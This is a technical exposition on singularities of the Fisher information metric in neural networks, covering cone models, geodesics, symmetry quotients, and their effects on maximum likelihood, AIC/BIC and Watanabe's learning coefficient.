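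This is good evidence that the linear network predicts which directions matter. However, the sharp boundary at 900 depends on rescaling the images, and it blurs when they keep their original variances. The counts are also consistent with Mao's explanation, since the architecture reduces 410,880 directions to 27,648 and weakly varying inputs reduce those to 900. Both experiments used small fully connected networks. The two physicists expect the result to extend to transformers, but this has not been measured.

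### Fisher and Hessian zeros, exact and approximate

Many measurements use the Hessian of the loss because it describes curvature during training. It matches $G$ at a perfect fit, but elsewhere the Hessian has another term, which depends on the remaining errors. For the linear unit with loss $\tfrac12(ab-\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the target product, the curvature along the null direction $(a,-b)$ is

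$$\frac{2ab\,(\eta-ab)}{a^2+b^2}.$$

At $a=b=1$ and $\eta=2$ this equals 1, although the direction has zero Fisher length. The symmetry orbit is a curve, so a straight step along its tangent leaves the orbit by a distance that is second order in the step size. When the loss has a slope across the orbit, this departure gives the loss curvature along the tangent.

The difference can be just as large at a singular point. In a one-input tanh network with all weights zero, $G$ is the zero matrix. Ziyin calculates that the Hessian for a training pair $(x,y)$ still has a block for each unit, with zeros on the diagonal and $-xy$ off the diagonal. When this block is averaged over the data, its eigenvalues are $\pm\mathbb{E}[xy]$.

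Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, also raises Hessian eigenvalues without affecting $G$. Ersoy and colleagues add the penalty $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(a^2+b^2)$ to the loss of the linear unit. At the minimum, where $a=b=\sqrt{\eta-\beta}$, the curvature along $(a,-b)$ is $2\beta$. With $\eta=1.2$ and $\beta=0.3$, that curvature is 0.6. The curvature is 1.8 in the direction that changes the product, which is the only one of the two that carries information about the data.

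Their study examines how informative directions arise as a task becomes more demanding. In the four-weight version of the model, the output is $a_1b_1x_1+a_2b_2x_2$. Before the task fixes either product, all four directions are null. Fixing $a_1b_1$ adds one outer product to the task's Fisher matrix and raises its rank to 1, and also fixing $a_2b_2$ raises it to 2. The two remaining null directions are the rescalings, which no further data can remove. The result holds for any set of independent requirements that the weights satisfy exactly, provided the weights are away from singular points. The rest of the detailed analysis covers only linear networks, so its value for finding what a nonlinear network has learned is still a conjecture.

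An exact symmetry direction is null for all inputs, and moving any distance along its orbit leaves the predictions unchanged. A sloppy direction has a small positive eigenvalue, so a long enough step does change the predictions. If the eigenvalue is $10^{-6}$ and $G$ stays roughly constant, a step of length 1,000 produces a divergence of about one half. Estimating the weights along that direction is possible, but it takes about a million times as many observations as along a direction with eigenvalue 1. New inputs, such as images that vary in a combination of pixels that was nearly constant before, can also make the direction stiff.

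The measured rank therefore depends on the threshold below which eigenvalues count as zero, and a small eigenvalue alone does not show that a unit is redundant.

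## Distances and shortest paths near a singularity

The rank of $G$ is the number of independent directions in which predictions can change at one weight setting. It does not determine the distance between two functions or the shortest path between them, because both depend on lengths added up along whole paths. Near a singularity, part of a path can have zero length.

### Merging equivalent weights

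Mathematicians call function space, where all equivalent weight settings count as one point, a quotient of parameter space.

In Gaussian regression, the function space is part of a much larger space that contains every function of $x$ with a finite mean square. The distance there is $\|f-g\|=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]}$, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is half its square. A path $\theta(t)$ through weight space has Fisher length

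$$\int \sqrt{\dot\theta^{T}G\,\dot\theta}\;dt=\int\left\|\frac{d}{dt}f(\cdot,\theta(t))\right\|dt ,$$

which is the ordinary length of the path that its functions trace out. A geodesic is a path that is locally shortest by this measure.

No path from $f$ to $g$ is shorter than the straight line between them, but the network can follow that line only if it can compute every function on it. The function halfway between $\tanh(x)$ and $\tanh(2x)$ needs two tanh units, so a one-unit network has to take a longer route.

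At typical weights of a tanh network, merging the weight settings that compute the same function only joins isolated points, so function space is as smooth there as weight space. Singular regions lose dimensions when merged. In a network with two tanh units and ten inputs, for example, setting the first unit's output weight $v_1$ to zero leaves a 21-dimensional set of weights, but these compute only single-unit functions, which take 11 numbers to describe.

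In a conference talk, Kohn (2025) described the function space of a feedforward network as a manifold with boundary and singularities. This space can also lack some of its limits. As $b$ tends to zero, $\tanh(bx)/b$ approaches the function $x$, which a tanh unit cannot produce with finite weights. The path from $b=1$ towards $b=0$ has finite Fisher length, although the outgoing weight $1/b$ grows without bound. If the shortest route between two functions passes through such a limit, no path through finite weights has the minimum length.

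### A tangent cone in place of a tangent plane

A smooth surface looks like a plane near each of its points, so adding two directions of travel gives a third. This fails at a singularity. Amari and colleagues summarise a theory that Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat published in 1997, which describes each distribution near a singular distribution $p_0$ by its distance $\xi$ from $p_0$ and a direction $\omega$. For small $\xi$,

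$$\log p(x,\xi,\omega)\approx\log p_0(x)+\xi\,v(x,\omega),$$

where $v$ is the score in direction $\omega$, scaled to have mean square 1. At $\xi=0$ every $\omega$ gives the same distribution. Away from it, the scores spread out from $p_0$ as the edges of a cone, called the tangent cone.

A single tanh unit shows that the cone need not be a plane. For each choice of incoming weights $w$, varying $a$ gives a line of functions $a\tanh(w\cdot x)$ through the zero function. The unit can move away from zero in the direction of $\tanh(x)$ or $\tanh(2x)$, but not in the direction of their sum, because by Sussmann's theorem the sum is not a multiple of a single tanh.

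In a network with two units, the singular points are the functions $s\tanh(w\cdot x)$ that one unit can compute. Changing $s$ and $w$ moves the function in finitely many independent directions. Switching on the second unit with incoming weights $w'$ adds a small multiple of $\tanh(w'\cdot x)$, and because $w'$ can take any value, these additions give infinitely many independent directions. Amari and colleagues find that the same happens in mixtures of Gaussians, where the distributions approach a single Gaussian from infinitely many independent directions as one component's proportion shrinks to zero.

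### Amari's cone

Exact distances are hard to compute in networks, so Amari and Ozeki studied a simpler model in 2001. The data are three-dimensional Gaussian vectors with unit variance, and their mean has to lie on a cone:

$$\mu=(\xi,\;c\,\xi\cos\theta,\;c\,\xi\sin\theta).$$

The constant $c$ sets how wide the cone opens. Positive and negative values of $\xi$ give two halves that meet at the tip, $\xi=0$, where $\theta$ has no effect. The derivatives of $\mu$ with respect to $\xi$ and $\theta$ are perpendicular, with squared lengths $1+c^2$ and $c^2\xi^2$, so

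$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1+c^2&0\\0&c^2\xi^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

A full turn of $\theta$ at fixed $\xi$ traces a circle of length $2\pi c|\xi|$. This length and the volume element $\sqrt{\det G}=c\sqrt{1+c^2}\,|\xi|$ both vanish at the tip, which corresponds to the whole line $\xi=0$ in the $(\xi,\theta)$ plane.

A hidden unit can have the same metric. Amari and colleagues consider a unit with two inputs, $v\,\varphi(x_1\cos\theta+x_2\sin\theta+b)$, whose incoming weights have length 1 and whose bias $b$ is fixed. For independent standard normal inputs,

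$$G=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbb{E}[\varphi(s+b)^2]&0\\0&v^2\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi'(s+b)^2]\end{pmatrix},$$

where $s$ is a standard normal variable. This has the form of the cone's metric, with $v$ in place of $\xi$. Take the activation $\varphi(u)=\mathrm{erf}(u/\sqrt2)$, an S-shaped function similar to tanh that makes the integrals easier. At $b=1$ the entries are about 0.494 and $0.263\,v^2$, and up to an overall scale they match a cone with $c\approx1.07$.

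### Geodesics around the tip

Apart from its tip, a cone is flat: one can cut it along a line and unroll it onto a table without stretching it. Let $r=\sqrt{1+c^2}\,|\xi|$ be the distance from the tip, and set $\psi=\kappa\theta$ with $\kappa=c/\sqrt{1+c^2}$. The length of a small step then satisfies

$$ds^2=(1+c^2)\,d\xi^2+c^2\xi^2\,d\theta^2=dr^2+r^2\,d\psi^2 ,$$

which is the formula for a plane in polar coordinates. One half of the cone unrolls into a sector of angle $2\pi\kappa$, and geodesics become straight lines.

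Seen from a point beside it, an infinite straight line spans an angle of $\pi$, however near or far it passes. So $\psi$ changes by $\pi$ along a complete geodesic that misses the tip, and the coordinate angle changes by

$$\Delta\theta=\frac{\pi}{\kappa}=\frac{\pi\sqrt{1+c^2}}{c}.$$

For $c=1$ this is about 255 degrees. The unrolled sector has the same angle at $c=1$, but the two angles differ for every other cone. The last column below is for two points on the same half, on opposite sides of it and at equal distance from the tip.

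| $c$ | Angle of the unrolled half | Coordinate angle swept by a geodesic | Closest approach of the shortest path, as a share of the endpoints' distance from the tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36° | 1,809° | 0.99 |
| 0.577 | 180° | 360° | 0.71 |
| 1 | 255° | 255° | 0.44 |
| 10 | 358° | 181° | 0.01 |

On a narrow cone with $c=0.1$, a geodesic winds around the axis about five times, but this does not make its path near the tip any longer. If its closest approach to the tip is $\rho$, the part within distance $R$ of the tip has length $2\sqrt{R^2-\rho^2}$, exactly as for a straight line in a plane.

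### Do shortest paths gather at singularities?

Amari and colleagues compare a singular point to a black hole to describe how learning moves, not which paths are shortest. On one half of their cone, shortest paths do not accumulate near the singularity at the tip. The shorter way round between two points always spans less than 180 degrees on the unrolled surface, so a straight segment connects them and misses the tip. For opposite points at distance 1 from the tip of the cone with $c=1$, this segment has length 1.79. The path through the tip has length 2, and the path along the circle has length 2.22.

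Geodesics look crowded in the coordinates $\xi$ and $\theta$. A geodesic makes half of its 255-degree sweep within $1.41\rho$ of the tip. If $\rho$ is tiny, a plot of the parameters shows $\xi$ staying almost at zero while $\theta$ swings through 127 degrees, even though the mean barely moves. The tip also makes geodesics converge. Two parallel lines that pass it on opposite sides later cross at an angle of 105 degrees, which is the angle missing from the unrolled surface.

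Any path between the two halves of the cone passes through the tip, because $\xi$ has to pass through zero. The shortest path runs straight to the tip and straight out again, so its length is the sum of the endpoints' distances from the tip, whatever their angles.

If a network's output layer is linear and otherwise unconstrained, the network can multiply its function by any constant. It can therefore compute every function on the straight line from $f$ to $-f$, which passes through the zero function. For the two-input unit above with $b=0$, the shortest path also goes through zero when the two functions are nearly negatives of each other. The entries of $G$ are now $\tfrac13$ and about $0.368\,v^2$, so the surface unrolls to 378 degrees, more than a full turn. The shortest path goes through zero when the incoming weights of the two units point more than about 171 degrees apart, once the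 outgoing weights are made positive.

Whether a shortest path passes through a singularity depends on the shape of function space around it. On a cone with a total angle of less than 360 degrees around its tip, shortest paths go around the tip. They can pass through the tip if the angle is more than 360 degrees or if a second cone is joined to the first there.

### Shortest paths in weight space

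A path through the tip is unique in function space but not in weight space. In weight space, one can go from $(\xi_1,\theta_1)$ to $(\xi_2,\theta_2)$ by lowering $\xi$ to zero, turning from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, and then moving out to $\xi_2$. The turn at $\xi=0$ adds no length, so turning the other way or adding any number of full turns gives a path of the same length.

The Fisher length of such a null curve is well defined and equals zero, although *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning* treats the distance along it as undefined. Because the length is zero, it cannot distinguish points on the curve. The usual geodesic equation also fails there because it needs $G^{-1}$, which does not exist.

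Equivalent weights can also be far apart when distance is measured along paths through weight space. The tanh units $(a,b)$ and $(-a,-b)$ compute the same function $f$, so their distance in function space is zero. Any continuous path between them must take $a$ through zero, where the output vanishes, so its length is at least $2\|f\|$. Moving $a$ to zero, changing the sign of $b$ and then moving $a$ to its new value gives a path of exactly this length.

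A path that swaps two hidden units can also pass through a singularity. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) constructs smooth paths between equivalent minima on which the incoming and outgoing weights of two units become equal and then swap. Gradient flow does not take such paths, because according to *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021), it never makes two units identical in finite time if no two are identical at the start. Identical units here have the same incoming and outgoing weights, so the result does not rule out a single outgoing weight crossing zero.

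Esser and Nielsen (2021), in *Towards Modeling and Resolving Singular Parameter Spaces using Stratifolds*, treat the cone with $c=1$ as a two-dimensional surface plus a separate point, because the tip has no tangent plane. They then replace it with a smooth surface,

$$\mu=\left(\xi,\;\sqrt{\xi^2+\epsilon}\,\cos\theta,\;\sqrt{\xi^2+\epsilon}\,\sin\theta\right),$$

whose narrowest circle has length $2\pi\sqrt\epsilon$. Turning now has a cost everywhere. At $\epsilon=0.01$, turning halfway around the narrowest circle adds 0.31 to a path between the halves.

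### Short distances do not slow training by themselves

An optimiser that took steps of fixed Fisher length would cross the neighbourhood of the tip as quickly as any other region of the same size. Ordinary gradient descent slows down there because it measures steps in weights. On the cone, the slope of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is proportional to $\xi$, so $\theta$ changes slowly near the tip. Each degree of change in $\theta$ also moves the mean by a distance proportional to $\xi$, so the mean moves around the cone at a speed proportional to $\xi^2$.

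Training paths do not have to be geodesics. A gradient step lowers the loss as steeply as possible from the current point, while a geodesic minimises length between two endpoints.

The blog post *Deep Learning Training Dynamics are not Fisher Geodesics* (2025) sets out a theory in which training approximately follows Fisher geodesics, which would explain why different optimisers often produce similar loss curves. Its author reports, without giving figures, that the prediction failed in practice, and attributes the failure to three assumptions: the bound on the deviation assumes very short training times, the noise calculation assumes that the model matches the data distribution, and the comparison between optimisers assumes that weights stay near their starting values. A further problem is that the theory takes the Fisher matrix of a wide random network to be close to a multiple of the identity,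 whereas the calculations by Karakida and colleagues give a few very large eigenvalues and many near zero.

Mao worked at a much larger scale but measured a different property, the distances between the predicted probabilities of about 150,000 image classifiers. The classifiers varied in architecture, optimiser, regularisation and starting weights. A three-dimensional embedding accounted for 76% of the stress, a measure of how well the embedding preserves these distances. Mao also measured training progress by projecting each training path onto a geodesic from uniform guesses to the correct labels.

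This shows that training visits a small part of the possible predictions, though a path in three dimensions can still bend. The reference geodesic also lies in the space of all predictions on the chosen images, so a network may not be able to follow it. Mao works in that space partly to avoid the singular geometry of the weights.

### Two hidden units and the cusp

The cone's distance from its tip grows in proportion to $\xi$. When two hidden units separate, function space opens up more slowly. In their 2018 paper, Amari and colleagues describe a two-unit network by the total outgoing weight $v=v_1+v_2$, the weighted average $w$ of the incoming weights, and two differences:

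$$u=w_2-w_1,\qquad z=\frac{v_2-v_1}{v_1+v_2}.$$

At $u=0$ the units overlap, and at $z=\pm1$ one of them has outgoing weight zero. All these settings compute $v\varphi(w\cdot x)$.

With one input, expanding the output for small $u$ gives

$$f\approx v\varphi(wx)+\frac v8\,\tau\,x^2\varphi''(wx)-\frac v{24}\,\sigma\,x^3\varphi'''(wx),$$

$$\tau=(1-z^2)u^2,\qquad \sigma=z(1-z^2)u^3 .$$

The first-order terms cancel because $w$ is the weighted average. In the coordinates $(\tau,\sigma)$, the overlap line and the lines $z=\pm1$ map to the origin. With several inputs, $u$ is the signed length of the difference vector, and its direction becomes a third coordinate.

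To find which values are possible, substitute the definitions:

$$\tau^3+\sigma^2=(1-z^2)^2u^6\ge0 .$$

The functions therefore lie outside the curve $\tau^3+\sigma^2=0$, which has a sharp point, or cusp, at the origin. They form two leaves, one with $\tau>0$, where the outgoing weights have the same sign, and one with $\tau<0$, where they have opposite signs. If $\tau=0$, then $\sigma=0$, so the leaves touch only at the single-unit function.

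Near the singularity, a path from one leaf to the other must pass through a single-unit function, just as a path between the halves of the cone passes through the tip. For an odd activation and at least two inputs, a longer path avoids single-unit functions by rotating one unit's incoming weights to the opposite direction, which is equivalent to changing the sign of its outgoing weight.

Moving the units past each other at fixed $z$ also traces a cusp. For $z=\tfrac12$, as $u$ goes from $-0.1$ to $0.1$, $\tau$ falls from 0.0075 to zero and returns to 0.0075, while $\sigma$ goes from $-0.000375$ to $0.000375$. The function approaches the single-unit function and then returns along almost the same path. Mixtures of two Gaussians have the same cusp, but only one leaf, because separating the two centres can only increase the variance.

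Shirodkar gives a general rule for how quickly Fisher length vanishes near a singularity. If the divergence from the singular function grows as $t^{2k}$ with distance $t$ along a path in weight space, the squared Fisher length of a unit step along the path is of order $t^{2(k-1)}$. Integrating its square root gives a Fisher distance of order $t^k$. The value of $k$ is 1 for an ordinary direction, 2 for separating two overlapping units, and 3 for the cubic model $y=w^3+\varepsilon$ at $w=0$. Halving the gap between two nearly identical units therefore divides their Fisher distance from the single-unit function by about four.

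### Dividing out the symmetries

Another way to build a quotient is to merge only the weights that a symmetry of the network connects. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, do this for networks with one hidden layer, using the symmetries that swap hidden units and rescale their weights. They restrict the weights to a regular set, where the only null directions come from rescaling. This excludes units with zero weights, colliding units and other linear dependences. The quotient of the regular set is a smooth manifold, with a metric defined by the network's outputs on a sample of inputs.

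Each small weight change can be split into a vertical part, which follows the symmetry, and a horizontal part, which changes the predictions. In the linear unit $y=abx$, the null direction $(a,-b)$ is vertical and $(b,a)$ is horizontal.

Their main example uses the quadratic activation, where $f(x)=\sum_i a_i(w_i\cdot x)^2$ depends only on the matrix $Q=\sum_i a_iw_iw_i^T$. With two or more units, this model has symmetries beyond swapping and rescaling units. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are positive, mixing the vectors $\sqrt{a_1}w_1$ and $\sqrt{a_2}w_2$ by a rotation leaves $Q$ unchanged. The definition of the regular set therefore excludes every such network unless one enlarges the symmetry group. Treating all weights with the same $Q$ as a single point avoids the problem.

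Even a smooth quotient metric does not determine the speed of gradient descent. For the linear unit with loss $\tfrac12(ab-\eta)^2$, gradient flow changes the product $p=ab$ at the rate

$$\dot p=(a^2+b^2)(\eta-p).$$

The weights $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ represent the same function, but the second pair learns about 50 times faster. Shirodkar's result for the quotient therefore requires an optimiser whose update commutes with the symmetry. The update in Adam, a common optimiser that scales each weight's step separately, does not.

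The regular set excludes collisions between units, which Saravanan and Salla study directly in *No Global Gauge in Neural Weight Space* (ICML 2026). Two interchangeable units can be described by the average and half the difference of their weights. Swapping the units keeps the average and reverses the difference, so the difference is defined only up to sign in the quotient. If the difference varies in a plane, it can be written as a complex number $z$ (not Amari's $z$), and $z^2$ is the same for $z$ and $-z$. Saravanan and Salla prove that every simple collision of two units has this form.

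When $z^2$ goes once around zero, $z$ makes only half a turn and ends at the negative of its starting value, which swaps the two units. So no continuous rule can label one of them "unit 1" all the way around. For example, sorting units by their first incoming weight makes the labels jump whenever those weights tie.

This quotient is still larger than function space because, when units overlap, it treats different splits of the same total outgoing weight as separate points. The obstacle matters for methods that process weights after putting them in a standard order. Recovering $z$ from $z^2$ magnifies small errors by $1/(2\sqrt\epsilon)$ when $|z^2|=\epsilon$, a factor of 50 at $\epsilon=10^{-4}$. Saravanan and Salla recommend several overlapping local rules instead of one global rule, and in their controlled experiments two rules were enough.

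## What singularities do to estimation and model selection

The Fisher metric $G$ also determines how precisely we can estimate the weights from data. The classical formulas for the error of an estimate and for choosing a model's size contain the inverse or the determinant of $G$, so they break down at singularities.

### Estimates at regular and singular points

In a regular model with $d$ parameters and true value $\theta_0$, suppose $\hat\theta$ is an unbiased estimate from $n$ independent observations, meaning that it equals $\theta_0$ on average over repeated data sets. Its covariance matrix is then at least $G^{-1}/n$ (the Cramér-Rao bound). The maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter that makes the observed data most probable, approaches this bound as $n$ grows, and its errors become Gaussian.

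The Gaussian result follows from a Taylor expansion. The derivative of the log-likelihood is zero at $\hat\theta$. If $s_i$ is the score of observation $i$ at $\theta_0$, then to first order

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\approx G\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0).$$

The left side is an average of independent terms, so it is approximately Gaussian with covariance $G/n$. Multiplying both sides by $G^{-1}$ gives an error with covariance $G^{-1}/n$. If $G$ is singular, it has no inverse, and the error depends on higher-order terms that the expansion leaves out.

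In the cubic model $y=w^3+\varepsilon$ with true value $w=0$, the maximum likelihood estimate is the cube root of the sample mean, so its error shrinks like $n^{-1/6}$ rather than the usual $n^{-1/2}$. With a million observations the typical error is about 0.1, compared with 0.001 for a regular parameter with Fisher information 1. The density of the estimate is proportional to $w^2\exp(-nw^6/2)$, which is zero at the true value and, at this sample size, has peaks at about $\pm0.093$.

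No unbiased estimate of the parameters exists on a curve of parameters that all give the same function. When $a=0$ in the tanh unit $a\tanh(bx)$, the data have the same distribution for every $b$, so no estimate can equal $b$ on average for every value of $b$. Amari and colleagues note that the function itself can still be estimated consistently from the data.

The classical formula can also be misleading near a singularity, even though $G$ has an inverse there. At $a=b=0.1$, the smaller eigenvalue of $G$ is about $10^{-6}$. With a million observations, the formula then gives a standard error of about 1 along the corresponding eigenvector, ten times the size of the weights.

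### Likelihood ratios that grow with the data

The likelihood ratio statistic is twice the log-likelihood at $\hat\theta$ minus twice the log-likelihood at $\theta_0$. It measures how much a model gains by fitting noise. In a regular model it is approximately $n(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^TG(\hat\theta-\theta_0)$. This has a chi-squared distribution with mean $d$, which does not depend on $n$.

At a singularity, the model can leave the true distribution along any direction $\omega$ of the tangent cone. With $\omega$ fixed, the best distance $\xi$ gives a gain of $Y_n(\omega)^2$, where

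$$Y_n(\omega)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n v(x_i,\omega)$$

is approximately a standard normal variable. Maximum likelihood also chooses $\omega$, so the statistic is the largest $Y_n(\omega)^2$ on the whole cone. Among $m$ nearly uncorrelated directions the largest value is about $2\log m$. The statistic therefore keeps growing if more data make more such directions usable.

*Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks* (Fukumizu, 2003) proves that the likelihood ratio statistic grows without bound as the number of observations $n$ increases if a tanh network has even one redundant hidden unit. With two redundant units, it grows at least as fast as a constant multiple of $\log n$. The proof of the $\log n$ bound uses two steep units that cancel everywhere except on a short interval of the input, where they form a bump. Bumps on separate intervals have uncorrelated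 scores, and $n$ observations can support about $n^\gamma$ of them for some small positive $\gamma$. The largest squared score is then about $2\gamma\log n$.

Amari and colleagues report a rate of $\log n$ for perceptrons under a certain condition, but the proof gives only a lower bound. Fukumizu also cites a case with a single redundant unit, a step function fitted to pure noise, where the growth is only $\log\log n$.

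Gaussian mixtures have the same slower rate. In 1985, Hartigan studied the effect of adding a second Gaussian with centre $\mu$ to a standard normal distribution that does not need one. The scores for two distant centres have a correlation of about $\exp(-(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/2)$, so well-separated centres provide almost independent chances to fit noise. Few observations lie farther from zero than $\sqrt{2\log n}$, which limits the number of usable centres to a power of $\log n$. The best fit to noise improves with the logarithm of that number, which gives a rate of $\log\log n$. Hartigan conjectured this rate, and Bickel and Chernoff proved it in 1993 for a quadratic approximation to the statistic, according to *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (2024).

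As $n$ grows from a thousand observations to a billion, $\log\log n$ rises only from 1.9 to 3.0, while $\log n$ rises from 6.9 to 20.7. The divergence therefore matters little in practice for mixtures but could matter for networks.

Both results require unbounded parameters. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) lists unbounded means as the condition for the mixture result, and the bumps in the network proof need arbitrarily steep units. If the weights stay within suitable bounds, the statistic of a redundant network has a limiting distribution, but it is not chi-squared. However, *On a surprising behavior of the likelihood ratio test* (2025) proves that the statistic diverges even with bounded centres if the model allows any distribution of centres and the true distribution is not concentrated on finitely many points.

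### AIC and BIC

AIC adds the number of parameters $d$ to the negative log-likelihood and selects the model with the smallest total. In a regular model, fitting noise raises the training log-likelihood by $d/2$ on average and lowers the log-likelihood of equally many new observations by $d/2$, so the penalty corrects for both. With unbounded weights, the increase in training log-likelihood from adding a redundant unit can grow without bound as the data grow, while the penalty for that unit stays fixed. With enough data, AIC therefore almost always selects the network with the redundant unit.

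BIC uses the penalty $\tfrac d2\log n$. It approximates the free energy $F_n$, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data after averaging over a prior distribution on its parameters. Write $K(\theta)$ for the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model. Near a regular point, $K$ is approximately $\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^TG(\theta-\theta_0)$, and the average requires the integral

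$$\int e^{-nK(\theta)}\,d\theta\approx\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{d/2}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det G}} .$$

The factor $n^{-d/2}$ produces BIC's penalty. If $G$ is singular, the formula divides by zero. Minimum description length selects the model that gives the shortest encoding of the data. Sun and Nielsen find that a formula for it also fails when $G$ is singular, because it contains the logarithm of $\det G$.

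They also remark that BIC would never select a deep network. For the CIFAR-10 network with 410,880 weights that Kühn and Rosenow studied, BIC's penalty with 50,000 images is about 2.2 million. Guessing uniformly among the ten classes gives a log-likelihood only 115,000 below that of a perfect fit, so BIC would rank guessing above the network even if the network fit the data perfectly.

### The learning coefficient

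Watanabe's formula replaces BIC's approximation:

$$F_n=nL_n(\theta_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1).$$

$L_n(\theta_0)$ is the average negative log-likelihood at the best parameter, and the last term stays bounded as $n$ grows. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ and its multiplicity $m$ describe the volume of parameters that nearly match the truth. As $\varepsilon$ tends to zero, the set where $K<\varepsilon$ has a volume proportional to

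$$\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log(1/\varepsilon))^{m-1}.$$

With $n$ observations, there is little evidence against parameters for which $K$ is below $1/n$. Setting $\varepsilon=1/n$ and taking the negative logarithm of the volume of the set where $K<\varepsilon$ gives the two penalty terms. In a regular model this set is a small ellipsoid with volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$, which gives the BIC penalty.

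For the tanh unit near $a=b=0$, the divergence from the zero function is proportional to $a^2b^2$. Take $K=a^2b^2$ with $a$ and $b$ uniform on the unit square. The condition $K<\varepsilon$ means $ab<s$, where $s=\sqrt\varepsilon$. For $a<s$ every $b$ qualifies, and for larger $a$ the values of $b$ below $s/a$ do. The area is therefore

$$s+\int_s^1\frac sa\,da=s\,(1+\log(1/s))=\sqrt\varepsilon\left(1+\tfrac12\log(1/\varepsilon)\right),$$

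so $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=2$. The regular case $K=a^2+b^2$ gives a quarter disc of area $\pi\varepsilon/4$ and $\lambda=1$. At $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ the singular set is about 10,000 times larger than the regular one.

*On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) states the usual definition of $\lambda$, through the poles of a zeta function, which confirms the result. For a uniform prior the function is the integral of $K^z$, here

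$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1(ab)^{2z}\,da\,db=\frac{1}{(2z+1)^2}.$$

Its largest pole is at $z=-\tfrac12$ and has order 2, so again $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=2$.

With a million observations, $\log n$ is 13.8 and $\log\log n$ is 2.6. The singular penalty is $\tfrac12\times13.8-2.6\approx4.3$, whereas the BIC penalty for two parameters is 13.8.

Redundancy in the weights has opposite effects on maximum likelihood, which picks the single direction that fits the noise best, and Bayesian averaging, which spreads probability over many weight settings that compute nearly the same function.

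The formula requires a bounded parameter set. As *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) points out, $\lambda$ depends on the unknown true distribution, so it cannot be determined from a network's architecture alone.

### Why a smooth prior favours smaller networks

A function that a smaller network can compute corresponds to a whole line or surface of weights in a larger one. Amari and colleagues explain that a smooth prior over the larger network's weights therefore gives more probability to the neighbourhood of such a function. For example, if $(a,b)$ is uniform on the unit square, the product $p=ab$ has density $-\log p$, which is infinite at $p=0$. The prior probability that $p$ is below 0.001 is 0.0079, about eight times what a uniform prior on $p$ would give.

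Amari and colleagues describe the preference as an infinitely large factor. That is true of the density at the singular point, but the probability of a small interval around it is finite. The data can also outweigh the preference, because the preference changes the free energy by an amount that grows like $\log n$, while a worse fit adds an amount that grows like $n$. At $n=10^6$, the penalty is 9.5 lower than BIC's, which offsets a worse fit of only about 0.00001 per observation.

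A different prior can remove the preference. Jeffreys' prior is proportional to $\sqrt{\det G}$, so it gives equal probability to regions of equal Fisher volume. On the cone model with coordinates $\xi$ and $\theta$, the divergence from the tip is proportional to $\xi^2$. Under a uniform prior on the coordinates, the region with divergence below $\varepsilon$ has probability proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. Jeffreys' prior has density proportional to $|\xi|$, so the probability is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ has its regular value of $1$. In neural networks, the integral of $\sqrt{\det G}$ may be infinite, and Sun and Nielsen propose a prior between Jeffreys' and a Gaussian.

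Gradient descent does not draw its weights from a Bayesian posterior, so this argument does not by itself explain which networks training finds.

### Reading the coefficient from the Fisher matrix

Resolution of singularities gives $\lambda$ in principle but is impractical for a network with millions of weights. In *Dead Directions*, Shirodkar derives part of $\lambda$ from the rule that a divergence proportional to $t^{2k}$ gives a squared Fisher length proportional to $t^{2(k-1)}$. On a straight line $\theta_0+tu$, where $u$ is a unit vector, the log ratio of the model's density to the true density starts with a term $a_k(x)\,t^k$, because any lower term would make the divergence larger. Its derivative is $k\,a_k(x)\,t^{k-1}$, and squaring and averaging gives

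$$u^TGu\approx k^2\,\mathbb{E}[a_k^2]\;t^{2(k-1)} .$$

A plot of $\log(u^TGu)$ against $\log t$ has slope $2(k-1)$, so the slope determines $k$. The values of $t$ with $t^{2k}<\varepsilon$ form an interval of length proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(2k)}$, so the direction contributes $1/(2k)$ to $\lambda$. An ordinary direction has $k=1$ and contributes $\tfrac12$.

For two overlapping tanh units with a single input, separating the units changes the output only at second order, so $k=2$ and this direction contributes $\tfrac14$ to the learning coefficient. The total outgoing weight and the average incoming weight are ordinary directions that add $\tfrac12$ each, which brings the coefficient to $\tfrac54$. Under BIC, each of the four weights would add $\tfrac12$, for a total of 2.

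With ten inputs, the units can separate in ten directions, each contributing $\tfrac14$, and eleven ordinary directions remain. The same method gives the coefficient when one unit's outgoing weight is zero and its incoming weights are free. In the last two rows of the table, the true function needs only one unit.

| Weights of two tanh units | Rank of $G$, ten inputs | $\lambda$, one input | $\lambda$, ten inputs |
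|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, both units needed | 22 | 2 | 11 |
| One outgoing weight zero | 12 | 3/2 | 6 |
| Units overlap | 11 | 5/4 | 8 |

With ten inputs, the Fisher metric has lower rank where two units overlap than where one unit has zero outgoing weight, but the learning coefficient is higher. A unit with zero outgoing weight can have any values for its ten incoming weights, whereas overlap requires two units to match on all ten. With enough data, a Bayesian posterior concentrates where the learning coefficient is lower, which is near zero outgoing weights for ten inputs and near overlap for one.

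Shirodkar's theorem about $\lambda$ covers only the one-input case. It requires that the parameters matching the truth form a smooth surface with exactly one degenerate direction across it, that the score has finite moments, and that the leading term $a_k$ is not a combination of the ordinary scores. A mixture of two Gaussians violates the last condition if their common variance is a free parameter, because raising the variance has the same leading effect as separating the centres. In that model $u^TGu$ still falls like $t^2$, but no eigenvalue of $G$ does.

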